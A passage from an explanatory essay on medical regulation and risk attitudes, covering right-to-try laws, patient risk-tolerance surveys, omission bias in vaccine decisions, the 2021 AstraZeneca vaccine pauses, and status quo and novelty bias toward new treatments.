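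Large companies also have little reason to bypass the FDA, since they need its approval. The agency can use confidential results from other patients to change a risky treatment plan, and both Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson want it involved. Singer, who supported the 2018 Right to Try Act, now says the law failed, though he credits it with making expanded access better known and pushing the FDA to simplify the application for it.

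By May 2026, 18 states had gone further and passed laws on treatments designed for one patient's genes, according to the Goldwater Institute's *Oklahoma Signs Right to Try 2.0 Into Law* (2026). The institute, which wrote the model law, argues that such treatments can't go through trials designed for large groups. A senator introduced a similar federal bill in June.

Montana allows people to get experimental treatments whether or not they are ill. A company whose drug has passed a phase 1 trial, which may involve as few as ten healthy people, can pay $12,500 to apply to a private review board (Hamzelou, 2026, *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward*). If the board approves, the company can sell the drug through licensed clinics at any price. The patient must give informed consent, and a health care provider must recommend the treatment. The first therapy to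 clear the process, in August 2026, combines sound with an antihistamine to treat hearing loss, according to Reason's *Montana is trying to break the FDA's monopoly on experimental treatments* (2026).

The FDA could still intervene. In *The Montana Experiment*, Geiger describes an investor's representative who has spent about a year asking biotech companies to take part. The representative says about 70% would do so if the FDA promised not to punish them.

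### A proposal to judge only safety

*Changing What We Ask Of The FDA* (Rangan, September 2026) proposes that the FDA check only the basic safety of drugs that patients or private insurers pay for. Patients, doctors and insurers would judge for themselves whether a drug worked. If Medicare or Medicaid, the large public insurance programmes, were going to pay, the government would also review effectiveness and cost. The article is a short piece of advocacy and does not estimate the proposal's effects. Rangan is a student who wrote it as a summer fellow at the Center for Modern Health, a free-market think tank.

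The proposal would stop the government from blocking a private purchase just because the benefit was small. But regulators can't judge whether a toxic cancer drug is safe enough without knowing its benefit. A fixed safety limit would bring back the problem of judging safety separately from benefit, which can keep out a drug that saves far more people than it kills.

Rangan's precedent is off-label prescribing, in which doctors use an approved drug for a purpose the FDA hasn't reviewed. This precedent is discouraging because 73% of off-label uses had little or no scientific support in a study of American office-based doctors in 2001, cited by Viscusi and Zeckhauser. Some of those treatments may have worked, but doctors and patients mostly hadn't waited for evidence.

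### How researchers measure risk tolerance

The maker of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, withdrew it in 2005 because a few patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. It went back on sale in 2006 under tight restrictions. Patients then had to decide whether having fewer relapses was worth a small chance of the infection. To find out how many patients would accept such a risk, regulators have to ask them.

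Researchers often do this with a discrete-choice survey. Each question describes two imaginary treatments, and the respondent picks one. For a drug like natalizumab, Treatment A might leave a patient with two relapses a year and no risk of infection, while Treatment B leaves one relapse and a 1 in 1,000 risk. Other questions change the numbers. Researchers then work out how much each feature adds to or subtracts from a treatment's score, *V*. In a common version of the model, the share of people who choose B is

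1 / (1 + e^−(*V*_B − *V*_A)).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that avoiding one relapse a year adds 0.6 to the score and each 1 in 1,000 risk of infection subtracts 0.2. Treatment B is then ahead by 0.4, and about 60% of people choose it. If its risk rises to 3 in 1,000, the scores are equal and people split evenly. The largest risk the average respondent will accept for one fewer relapse a year is therefore 0.6/0.2, or 3 in 1,000.

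### From preferences to an approval threshold

*Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) uses a survey of this kind to set a standard of proof. Its example is a hypothetical heart failure device that kills 0.5% of patients within 30 days and causes complications in 10%. Patients face these risks whether or not the device works. If it does, they gain an extra year of life, though with marked limits on physical activity.

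The survey answers implied that a false approval was 3.5 times as bad for the average patient as a false rejection. Chaudhuri and colleagues used this ratio in a Bayesian decision analysis, the method Montazerhodjat and Lo used for pancreatic cancer, and assumed that the device had a 50% chance of working. For a trial with 600 patients in each arm, the best significance threshold was 3.2%, slightly looser than the usual 2.5%. At that threshold, the trial would have an 83.2% chance of detecting a working device, compared with 80% at the usual threshold.

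In a trial of this size, the 2.5% threshold is ideal only for someone who thinks a false approval is nearly five times as bad as a false rejection. Patients can therefore mind false approvals more than false rejections and still want a looser standard. The ideal threshold also depends on the device.

| Imagined device | How many times worse a false approval is | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| As described above | 3.5 | 3.2% |
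| No deaths from the device | 2.3 | 4.5% |
| 1% die from the device | 6.2 | 2.0% |
| 5% have complications | 1.05 | 7.7% |
| 12.5% have complications | 10.3 | 1.3% |
| Adds 0.8 years instead of 1 | 36.3 | 0.4% |

These figures also imply that, in exchange for the extra year, the average respondent would accept the 10% chance of complications and up to about a 1.8% chance of dying from the device. With the original risks, the device would have to add at least about nine months of life to be worth having.

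Patients differed widely around the averages. For the more risk-tolerant patients, who were more likely to have had a heart device before, the best threshold was 9.4%. For the risk-averse group, the device wasn't worth having even if it worked, so the best policy was to reject it without a trial. A threshold of 3.2% suits neither group, so the study is better evidence that patients differ than that regulators should adopt that threshold.

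The survey also has limits. Patients who already have a device may be more tolerant of risk because they know what living with one is like, but the survey could not include patients who had died because of a device. It asked about a hypothetical device, and device makers funded it along with the FDA.

### Risks nobody has measured

Survey researchers can tell respondents that a device kills 0.5% of patients, but someone considering a new treatment may have no such figure. AIDS activists came to see this as a serious problem with early access. In June 1994, members of several groups asked the FDA not to invite an early application for saquinavir, the first of a new class of AIDS drugs. According to Treatment Action Group's *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA* (1994), poorly studied drugs put patients in "a deadly double bind". People who refused such a drug might lose years of life if it worked,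 and people who took it might waste their money and die sooner if it didn't.

Some of the signatories had campaigned for faster access and disliked the results. Harrington (1996), in *Access Versus Answers*, recalls the approval of ddC for use with AZT on weak evidence. In the one solid study, twice as many patients died in the first year on ddC alone as on AZT. Roche, the maker, had promised further studies but never carried them out. Kessler, the head of the FDA, described the activists' request as "an extraordinary plea" in his *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture* (1994).

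Supporters of patient choice can reply that a regulator doesn't know the missing figure either, and that a doctor can explain the range of possibilities. A patient with months to live may reasonably accept a wide range. This reply is good when the evidence is thin because the disease is rare or the drug is new, but much weaker when a company could have collected more evidence and didn't, since giving patients access removes the pressure to collect it.

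### Access that starves trials

If patients can get a new drug without joining a trial, fewer may agree to random assignment. Beginning in 1989, doctors put 16,000 people on the AIDS drug ddI through Parallel Track, a programme separate from the trials. It took until 1992 for a trial to confirm that switching from AZT to ddI helped patients, and then only modestly. Harrington thinks a much larger trial could have produced the answer within six months and made Parallel Track unnecessary.

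Right to try has probably drawn few patients away from trials, because it is little used and covers only people who can't join one. But doctors have learned almost nothing from it. According to the FDA's summary, the agency did not use the clinical outcomes from any of the 21 drugs in its reviews. Montana's law is more likely to draw patients away from trials, because it doesn't require them to try to join one first.

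Researchers can gather evidence about a new drug while giving patients access to it. The maker of another AIDS drug, d4T, gave it to 27,000 people through Parallel Track and compared two doses, finding the lower one safer. For saquinavir, the activists proposed a large, simple trial that would let patients take most other AIDS drugs alongside it. Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty* reported a plan for 18,000 participants, half of them on a placebo. The activists also wanted a separate programme for people who had run out of treatments.

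They didn't get a trial that size, but Roche doubled one of its trials to 3,000 people. The activists designed Abbott's trial of a similar drug, ritonavir, and everyone in it could also take the older drugs. In early 1996 Abbott announced that ritonavir had halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS. Patients who started taking it after that knew much more about what they were choosing.

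### Selling hope

When Roche refused to release ddC early, thousands of desperate patients bought it from underground suppliers. The FDA found that some pills contained none of the drug and others contained ten times the recommended dose, enough to cause permanent nerve damage. This counts against unregulated sellers, but also against leaving patients with no legal source.

The federal right-to-try law bars companies from making a profit, which limits exploitation but gives them little reason to supply drugs. Montana's law allows profit. Niklas Anzinger, who helped draft it, argues that sparing small companies the cost of large trials will make treatments cheaper and more widely available. He is not neutral, since he also assembled the state's only active review board and founded a biotech hub in Honduras. Arthur Caplan, a medical ethicist, compares the programme to gambling, while *Reason*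 replies that regulators gamble too, but with other people's health.

That reply has some merit, since a regulator who wrongly rejects a drug doesn't suffer the consequences. But a seller doesn't suffer the consequences of a bad decision either, and unlike the regulator, it earns more when patients are too hopeful. Patients may also be drawn to a treatment just because it is new. Montana could reduce the danger by letting companies charge only while they publish the results for every patient they treat, including those who get worse.

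## Is harm from a treatment worse than harm from going without it?

Supporters of equal counting give a death caused by a treatment the same weight as a death from the untreated disease (*w* = 1). Many other people give the death caused by the treatment more weight. Psychologists have measured this extra weight in studies of vaccination, and some consider it a mistake, but people can also have moral or practical reasons for it.

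### The flu vaccine experiments

In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic in which their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that most participants set a limit well below 9. Their average limit was about 5, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

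A parent with a limit of 5 deaths in 10,000 treats one death from the vaccine as equal to two from the flu, so *w* is 2. That parent would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000, leaving the child with the higher risk of dying from the flu.

In another version, some children belonged to a "risk group" for death from the vaccine, but parents could not find out whether their own child was in it. The overall death rate was unchanged. According to *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (2000), a reprint of the 1990 article, participants became even more reluctant to vaccinate, and not because they assumed their child was in the group. A risk group for death from the flu made no difference. It usually makes sense to find out who is vulnerable before acting, but here nobody could. People considering new treatments are often in this position, because doctors suspect that some patients are more vulnerable before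 they can tell which ones.

Reluctance to vaccinate fell sharply when participants learned that the children the vaccine killed would have died of the flu anyway. Participants seem to have been troubled mainly by the thought of killing a child who would otherwise have lived.

Baron and Ritov also describe an experiment by Spranca and colleagues about a treatment for an existing disease. In one version, the disease carried a 20% risk of brain damage and the treatment replaced it with a 15% risk. In another, the disease carried a 15% risk and the treatment replaced it with a 20% risk. Participants rated the decision not to treat more highly than the decision to treat when both left a patient with the same risk.

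### Parents who refused the whooping cough vaccine

In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994) looked for the same pattern in parents' real decisions. They posted surveys to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the pertussis (whooping cough) vaccine. According to the American radio station KVNF (2015), one question concerned a flu that kills 10 in 10,000 young children and a vaccine that kills 5 in 10,000.

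Of the 103 people who replied, 43 had not vaccinated their children or did not intend to. These 43 were more likely than the others to think the vaccine was more dangerous than going without it. They were also more likely to show omission bias, even after the researchers controlled for those beliefs.

The parents surveyed subscribed to a magazine that had covered this dispute, so they weren't typical, and nearly half of them didn't reply. The survey therefore can't show how common omission bias is. It also can't show whether the bias led parents to refuse the vaccine, since those who had already refused may have answered the hypothetical question in a way that justified their decision.

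*Nudging Immunity* describes a study by DiBonaventura and Chapman in which adults imagined having a 10% chance of catching a disease and decided for themselves whether to take a vaccine that might cause the same disease. Many refused the vaccine even when its risk was 9% or lower, and the more reluctant participants were less likely to accept a free vaccination in real life. Because both risks were of the same illness, a belief that the side effect was worse than the disease can't explain the refusals.

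### Connolly and Reb's challenge

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, doubt that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate. In their study of 103 students and 192 other adults, a clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate when the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced. A general preference for inaction would have led most people to decline. They also found faults in earlier measures that could make most people appear to oppose vaccination when they didn't.

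Few participants mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choices. Their intentions depended more on how much they expected to regret each possible bad outcome, which led some toward the vaccine and others away from it. Connolly and Reb add that even a real reluctance to vaccinate wouldn't necessarily be a bias. Regret is unpleasant, and adults deciding for themselves can reasonably try to avoid it. Avoiding regret is a weaker excuse for a parent, because the child bears the extra risk.

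In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov (2004) replied with new experiments, in which they used better methods and still found omission bias. They accepted that some people are instead biased toward action. They also concluded that people object mainly to causing harm directly and less to action as such. In their view, omission bias would be a concern even if only a substantial minority showed it.

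The two sets of findings are compatible, because most people may vaccinate when the risks are equal while a minority refuses even a vaccine that is clearly safer than the disease.

A later meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), combined 21 samples from 13 articles. On average, people judged harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate difference (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). There were some signs of publication bias towards positive results, but the effect survived most corrections for it. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. It may therefore influence how people judge a doctor or official who causes a death more than it influences their own choices about risky treatments.

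### Doing harm and allowing it

Baron and Ritov call the tendency a bias because it stops people from achieving their goals. That label is fair if a parent's only goal is to keep the child alive. But many people believe that killing someone is worse than letting someone die. A surgeon is not allowed to kill a healthy person and use the organs to save two patients, even though more people would live.

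Baron and Ritov mention a similar argument about hurricanes. Some people thought governments shouldn't seed a storm's clouds to alter it, even if this reduced the total damage, because the altered storm would hurt different people and the government would be responsible.

The surgeon sacrifices one person to save two others, whereas a parent who accepts the flu vaccine lowers the same child's risk of death from 10 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. Some of the children who died from the vaccine would have survived without it, and this seems to be what troubled Ritov and Baron's participants. But parents have to decide beforehand, when vaccination gives every child a better chance of living.

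The distinction matters more when one group takes the risk and another gets most of the benefit. *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic* (Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2022) discusses vaccinating young adults against COVID-19 partly to protect older people. Officials who looked only at the total benefit could approve a vaccine that was likely to harm the young adults who took it, but counting only the benefit to the recipient would stop people from taking a small risk for a vulnerable relative.

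Pugh and colleagues suggest a compromise. Officials would allow a vaccine if it clearly benefited the people who took it. If the benefit to them was smaller, officials could still allow the vaccine if that benefit met a lower minimum and the vaccine protected enough other people. Setting the lower minimum at zero would rule out any vaccine expected to do its recipients more harm than good.

A regulator who rejects a drug may also be doing more than allowing harm. Rejection stops willing patients from getting a drug that a company is ready to sell, which is more like holding back a rescuer than failing to attempt a rescue.

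### Consent, healthy patients and trust

A patient who accepted a known risk has less reason to complain about the result than one whose doctor never mentioned it. Patients can't specifically consent to a harm that nobody has thought of, which is a strong reason to tell them how much remains unknown about a new treatment. But consent gives little reason to count a death from treatment as worse than a death from the untreated disease when patients understand the treatment's risk, because they accepted that risk and did not agree to catch the disease.

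Another argument for raising *w* is that vaccines go to healthy people. *Vaccine Hesitancy* points out that the benefits of vaccines can be measured accurately only across a population, while their harms, real or alleged, appear in individuals. Healthy people also have less to gain because they may never catch the disease. But an accurate estimate of the benefit already includes that possibility, so raising *w* too would count it twice. A healthy 30-year-old killed by a vaccine does lose more years of life than an 85-year-old killed by an infection, but that is a reason to count years of life lost, whatever the cause of death.

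A treatment death may also frighten other people away from treatments that would help them. Pugh and colleagues imagine a vaccine that is 90% effective but kills or seriously harms half the people who receive it. It would be a good choice for anyone whose risk from the disease was above about 55%, since 0.9 × 55% is roughly 50%. But using it might damage confidence in other vaccines, and any resulting deaths would belong in the calculation, with *w* still at 1.

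Some patients also won't take a treatment that is only slightly better than nothing, as Randall feared. If only a tenth of patients take it, approval does a tenth of the expected good, while the cost of reviewing and monitoring the treatment hardly changes. Pugh and colleagues suggest finding out how large a benefit people want before accepting a vaccine, and using the answer to help set the standard. Because low uptake reduces the good that approval does, requiring a minimum benefit can be sensible even if a death caused by treatment is no worse than any other.

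### Regulators who want to avoid blame

An official may be cautious simply to avoid blame, and the law can encourage this. Baron and Ritov noted in 1994 that drug companies were liable for harm from well-made, compulsory vaccines but not for harm caused by failing to produce a vaccine. *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2* (Faranda, Alberti and colleagues, 2021) reports that in March 2021 Italian authorities investigated health workers for manslaughter after people they had vaccinated against COVID-19 died of blood clots. A death from COVID-19 while waiting for a dose could not lead to such an investigation, because no one had vaccinated the person who died.

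Blame avoidance is easy to confuse with the moral reasons because it usually leads to the same decision. One test is whether the official would still reject the treatment if nobody could ever trace a death to the decision. Someone who believes that killing is worse than letting die still would, but someone who only feared blame would not. Officials who say they are protecting public trust should also want evidence that their caution protects it.

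### What regulators knew when they paused the AstraZeneca vaccine

Many European countries had to make such a decision in March 2021, only weeks after they began using AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Denmark paused its use after a vaccinated person died. *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021), a statement of 11 March by the German vaccine regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, reported 30 cases of blood clots among more than 5 million vaccinated Europeans. That was no more than would be expected without the vaccine, and the institute saw no evidence that the vaccine had caused the Danish death.

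Four days later the institute recommended a pause. The total number of clots still looked ordinary, but the institute had noticed a cluster of a rare kind, in which veins that drain the brain become blocked while the patient is short of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *FAQ* (2021) counted seven cases by 15 March, three of them fatal, in people aged about 20 to 50. According to Pugh and colleagues, Germany had vaccinated 1.6 million people by then, so the rate was about 1 in 230,000, significantly higher than in unvaccinated people.

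By 16 March, 17 EU countries had suspended the vaccine, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. The United Kingdom kept using it. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency (EMA) concluded that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks and that a link with the rare clots was possible but unproven (notice republished by Cyprus's Press and Information Office, 2021). The next day the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2021) put the rate of reported cases in Germany at about 1 per 100,000 vaccinations, more than twice the rate four days earlier.

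Most of the countries resumed vaccination within about a week, though Denmark and Norway never did. In April, EMA's *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) reported a review of 86 cases of two rare types of clot, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million people. That is about 1 case in 290,000 and 1 death in 1.4 million. The agency listed the clots as a very rare side effect.

### The risks at different ages

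These averages hide large differences between age groups. The Guardian's *How the rate of ICU admissions prevented by having the AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021) gives estimates for people with a low risk of exposure, based on roughly the level of infection in the UK that March. The figures came from the Winton Centre, a Cambridge University group that works on explaining risk, and cover 16 weeks of protection. The last column of the table shows intensive care admissions prevented divided by serious harms caused. If an intensive care admission and a serious clot are equally bad, this ratio is the highest *w* at which the vaccine is still worth having.

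| Age | Intensive care admissions prevented per 100,000 | Serious harms caused per 100,000 | Highest *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 26 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 | about 70 |

Someone with a *w* of 2, like the average reluctant participant in Ritov and Baron's experiment, would decide the same way as someone with a *w* of 1, turning the vaccine down for people in their twenties and accepting it for everyone older. The level of infection affects the decision more. When exposure was high, the vaccine prevented 6.9 admissions per 100,000 people in their twenties and was worth having for them up to a *w* of about 6.

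Studies of deaths and medical records also found that the balance was worst for young adults. *A Quantitative Benefit–Risk Analysis of ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccine among People under 60* estimated from Italian data that the vaccine prevented 0.7 COVID-19 deaths for each death it caused among people aged 20 to 29. The uncertainty range was 0.27 to 2.11, so the vaccine might have saved lives on balance even in that group. The benefits were clearer at older ages.

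*Balancing Benefits and Harms of COVID-19 Vaccines* examined records from Lombardy and found extra harm only in women under 50, about one case for every 23,000 vaccinated. In the same group, vaccination prevented one bad outcome from COVID-19 for about every 3,000 vaccinated.

These comparisons are between getting the vaccine and getting none. Another vaccine without this side effect would be better for young adults, if they could get it soon. For France, where other vaccines were available, *Benefits and risks associated with different uses of the COVID-19 vaccine Vaxzevria* found that AstraZeneca's vaccine did more good than harm in people aged 55 and over, while in young adults the risks at least matched the benefits.

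### Deaths during the pauses

Faranda and colleagues used an epidemic model to estimate how many deaths a pause would cause. They assumed each country was giving 100,000 doses a day. In the model, a seven-day pause led to about 790 extra deaths in Italy and 160 in France, and a 14-day pause led to about 1,700 in Italy and 430 in France.

They compared these figures with a worst case of about 300 deaths from clots in each country, but that total covers 500 days of vaccination. Over seven days, their worst case would be about 4 deaths. Even at the later German rate of 1 case per 100,000, 700,000 people would have about 7 cases, not all of them fatal.

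The estimates for COVID-19 are probably too high. The model applies a 1.5% death rate every day to everyone who is infected, and people stay infected for nearly three days on average, so it counts each death almost three times. Giving twice as many doses after the pause would also roughly halve the loss. Adjusting for both would reduce the seven-day figures to about 150 deaths in Italy and 30 in France. These figures are still rough because the model ignores differences in age, but they are well above the number of deaths from clots.

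Also, a pause prevents clots only if it changes what happens afterwards. If the same people get the same vaccine a week later, they face the same risk of a clot and have spent an extra week without protection from COVID-19. The pauses gave regulators time to investigate, and some countries then limited the vaccine to older people. But regulators can investigate and warn patients about symptoms while vaccination continues.

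In late March, EMA's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine* still reported no sign that age affected the risk of these clots. But regulators knew that COVID-19 was far more dangerous for older people. According to Pugh and colleagues, it killed about 0.3% of infected people aged 55 to 59 and 8.3% of those over 80. Even if the vaccine had caused all seven of the German cases, its benefit to older people would have far outweighed its risk. Pausing it only for younger adults would have protected the people with least to gain from it, and led to far fewer deaths than pausing it for everyone. A full pause was hard to justify unless a country had enough of another vaccine.

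### Confidence after the pauses

Supporters hoped the pauses would show the public that regulators took safety seriously, while critics feared they would scare people away from vaccination. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) examined whether vaccination slowed more in 19 countries that paused and then resumed than in 9 that never paused. First doses of all COVID-19 vaccines were 0.52% lower after a pause and full vaccination was 1.49% lower, but both differences could easily have been due to chance.

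People in the nine other countries had also heard about the clots and the pauses, so their confidence may have fallen too. Vaccines were also scarce, and a country can use all its doses even if some people have become unwilling, because others are waiting. Jain and Lorgelly adjusted for supply, but uptake is still an imperfect measure of confidence during a shortage.

Jain and Lorgelly cite a poll from that month in which people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain were more likely to call the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe than safe, unlike in earlier polls. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* found that hesitancy rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the suspension and that most of the increase was short-lived. These results give little support to the hope that a pause would build trust or to the fear that it would do lasting damage.

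### What evidence could settle

Researchers could test whether the extra weight people give to treatment deaths is a mistake. They could offer people two options with the same total chance of death and explain that only the cause differs. People who then change their minds probably misunderstood the choice. Those who still prefer the risk from the disease have a real preference, which they are entitled to follow when choosing for themselves. Studies of future pauses could measure effects on confidence more reliably once there are enough doses for everyone.

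Neither kind of study can show whether a regulator should impose a *w* of 2 on patients who don't share it, because that is a value judgement. When the same people take the risk and receive the benefit, the case for a *w* of 1 is strong, because it gives each of them the best chance of living. But if young adults would take a risk mainly to protect older people, even exact figures wouldn't settle how much risk officials may let or ask them to take.

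## Are people too wary of new treatments, or too drawn to them?

Omission bias makes people reluctant to cause harm by acting. People can also turn down a new treatment simply because they are used to the old one. But some patients ask for the newest treatment before anyone knows much about it, so it isn't obvious which way people err.

### Status quo bias

Status quo bias is a preference for the present state just because it is the present one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, looked for it by giving students the same options in two versions of a question. In one version, the student had inherited money and chose among four investments. In the other, much of the inheritance was already in one of the four, and the student decided whether to move it. Moving it would incur no significant taxes or fees.

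Options tended to be more popular when they were the existing choice. Extrapolating from their results, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimate that if two options were equally popular in a neutral choice, making one the status quo would raise its share from 50% to 59%. With four equally popular options, its share would rise from 25% to 38.5%. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the original scenarios with about 600 Americans and found strong support for status quo bias in three.

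Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied a real decision. Harvard employees could change their health insurance every year, but only about 3% did. The table shows the share of employees in 1986 who had the standard Blue Cross plan, which had dominated at the start of the decade.

| Age | Joined a plan in 1985 or 1986 | Joined before 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| 21–31 | 6.4% | 27.4% |
| 32–41 | 12.4% | 33.0% |
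| 42–51 | 22.7% | 43.1% |
| 52–61 | 24.7% | 50.0% |

New employees, who had no existing plan to stick to, were far less likely to choose Blue Cross. But some of the older employees may have had a good reason to stay, since the plan let them keep their own doctors. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version that also let members choose their doctors, 466 employees moved to it in a year, while very few moved to rival plans.

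Patients may have similar reasons for staying with an old drug. Someone who has taken a drug for ten years without trouble knows something about how it affects them that they couldn't learn from a trial of a new drug. Staying with the old drug is a bias only if the patient has no such reason or gives it too much weight.

### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) suggest a way to detect status quo bias, which they developed for arguments about enhancing human intelligence. People who think it would be bad to change something in either direction are claiming that the present level is about the best available. This would be a lucky coincidence, so they should be able to explain it. If they can't, they may have status quo bias.

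In the contrast agent example, a hospital uses Old Drug, which kills 1 patient in 100,000. Its head of radiology refuses to switch to New Drug, which probably kills 1 in 150,000, because she thinks Old Drug's long record is worth the extra deaths. Someone then offers her a third agent, which kills 1 in 75,000 but has a record twice as long as Old Drug's. If she refuses that too, she has to explain why the hospital already has the right balance between a long record and a low death rate.

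She may have a good answer. After decades of use, doctors have probably discovered most of what Old Drug does, so a longer record would add little. New Drug's trials could have missed much more. Bostrom and Ord accept that risk can justify leaving things alone, but only if the expected losses from a change are greater than the expected gains. Unknown effects can also be good. Another possible reason to keep Old Drug is that the hospital's staff would have to learn to use a different drug if it switched.

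Bostrom and Ord add a second test to account for the burden of changing. In a medical version, a factory fire cuts off the supply of Old Drug, and the hospital has to use New Drug for a year until Old Drug becomes available again. If the head of radiology would then rather stay with New Drug, her original refusal to switch begins to look like attachment to whatever the hospital was using.

This version is less reliable in medicine because a year of use also provides evidence about the drug. She might stay with New Drug because it had caused no common problems, although one hospital could hardly detect a death rate of 1 in 50,000. It would be fairer to ask what she would do if she had learned nothing about the drug during the year.

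The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think. They acknowledge that it gives a less definite answer when the proposed change is large, as a switch to an unfamiliar kind of treatment often is. The test can show that someone has given no reason for preferring the old treatment, but not that the new one is better.

### The penalty for being new

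The first COVID-19 vaccines let researchers measure how wary people were of a new technology. Conventional vaccines usually contain a weakened or killed virus, or a piece of one. An mRNA vaccine contains genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognise.

*Assessing the impact of novelty and conformity on hesitancy towards COVID-19 vaccines* (Leong, Jin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 35,173 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, India and Germany, in February and March 2021. Each person read a short description of either a conventional or an mRNA vaccine. Participants were told that the vaccine was free and endorsed by the government, and were given an imaginary figure for how many people in their country had already taken it. On average, 52.1% said they were "very likely" to accept the conventional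 vaccine and 48.7% the mRNA one.

After adjusting for age, country and other differences, Leong and colleagues found that the new technology lowered the odds of greater willingness by 14.2%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a person with a 50% chance of accepting would drop to about 46%. The reduction was largest in Russia, at 24.2%, and in Mexico it was too small to distinguish from chance.

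The imaginary uptake figure made much more difference than the technology.

| Share of the country already vaccinated | Very likely to accept conventional | Very likely to accept mRNA | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 31.7% | 3.4 |
| 20% | 52.4% | 49.6% | 2.8 |
| 80% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 3.5 |

People have good reason to be more willing to take a vaccine once millions have had it, because serious harms that appear quickly would probably have been noticed. But the gap didn't narrow as more people took mRNA vaccines, which suggests that lack of experience wasn't the only objection to them. Some participants may have feared harms that take years to appear. Others may have believed false stories about the technology, which were common at the time.

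Zimmermann, Somasundaram and Saha (2023) measured the penalty differently in *Adoption of New Technology Vaccines*, by finding how much more effective a new-technology vaccine had to be before people would take it. They ran four main studies with 1,796 people in total, and five smaller ones. According to their summary, *Overcoming Consumer Resistance to New Technology*, participants wanted 19% more efficacy on average. Someone satisfied with a conventional vaccine that was 70% effective would therefore want a new one to be about 83% effective.

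Whether that is too much to ask depends on the person's risk from the disease. Among people with a 1 in 100 chance of dying of COVID-19, 13 points of efficacy against death would save about 1.3 lives per 1,000, far more than any plausible allowance for undiscovered harms. Among people with a 1 in 100,000 chance, they would save about 1.3 lives per million, and the same demand could be reasonable.

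The real mRNA vaccines were more than effective enough to meet the average participant's demand. Leong and colleagues put their efficacy at 94–95%, compared with less than 70% for conventional vaccines. A typical participant who knew those figures should have preferred an mRNA vaccine despite being wary of it.

People demanded more extra efficacy if they distrusted their government, were slow to adopt new technology in general, or particularly disliked small chances of loss. Unlike Leong and colleagues, Zimmermann and colleagues found that people became less averse to the new technology when they heard that many others had taken the vaccine. But they warn that such messages could lead people to overlook uncertainty they ought to take seriously.

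### When people see the numbers

In *Which vaccine attributes foster vaccine uptake?*, by contrast, Stöckli, Spälti and colleagues found that respondents slightly preferred mRNA vaccines to the more established types. Their experiment included 5,432 people in France, Germany and Sweden. Each person compared eight pairs of imaginary vaccines and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to take each one. The vaccines varied in seven ways, including technology, effectiveness, country of origin and rate of severe side effects.

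A vaccine's technology affected people's ratings much less than its effectiveness and safety did. Raising effectiveness from 55% to 95% increased the average rating from 4.68 to 5.57. Cutting the rate of severe side effects from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 increased it from 4.94 to 5.30.

The most important difference between the two studies is probably that Stöckli and colleagues told people how effective and how safe each vaccine was. People in Leong and colleagues' survey had no such figures, so they could reasonably take a vaccine's new technology as a sign that it might have unknown harms. People who were given a figure for severe side effects had less reason to rely on newness. If so, much of the penalty comes from what people infer about a new technology rather than from a dislike of novelty itself.

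Information about the technology can't explain the whole difference, because both studies described how the vaccines worked. Timing may have contributed, since Stöckli and colleagues ran their experiment from late March to late April 2021, just after the pauses in the use of AstraZeneca's vaccine. That vaccine used a harmless virus to carry genetic material into cells, one of the technologies in the experiment. Some respondents may have liked mRNA mainly because the paused vaccine didn't use it.

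The experiment also made the choice easier than it is in real life. Nobody could have known in 2021 that a new vaccine would have a severe side effect in exactly 1 person in 1,000,000. Respondents may have accepted the new technology because the researchers removed the ambiguity that normally makes people hesitate.

Favorable data on a vaccine had less effect on people who distrusted vaccines generally. The most hesitant quarter of respondents gave even highly effective vaccines an average score of 4.62, while strong supporters of vaccination gave the least effective ones 5.30. A person who refuses every vaccine isn't showing wariness of new treatments in particular.

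### Neurologists who keep patients on the same drug

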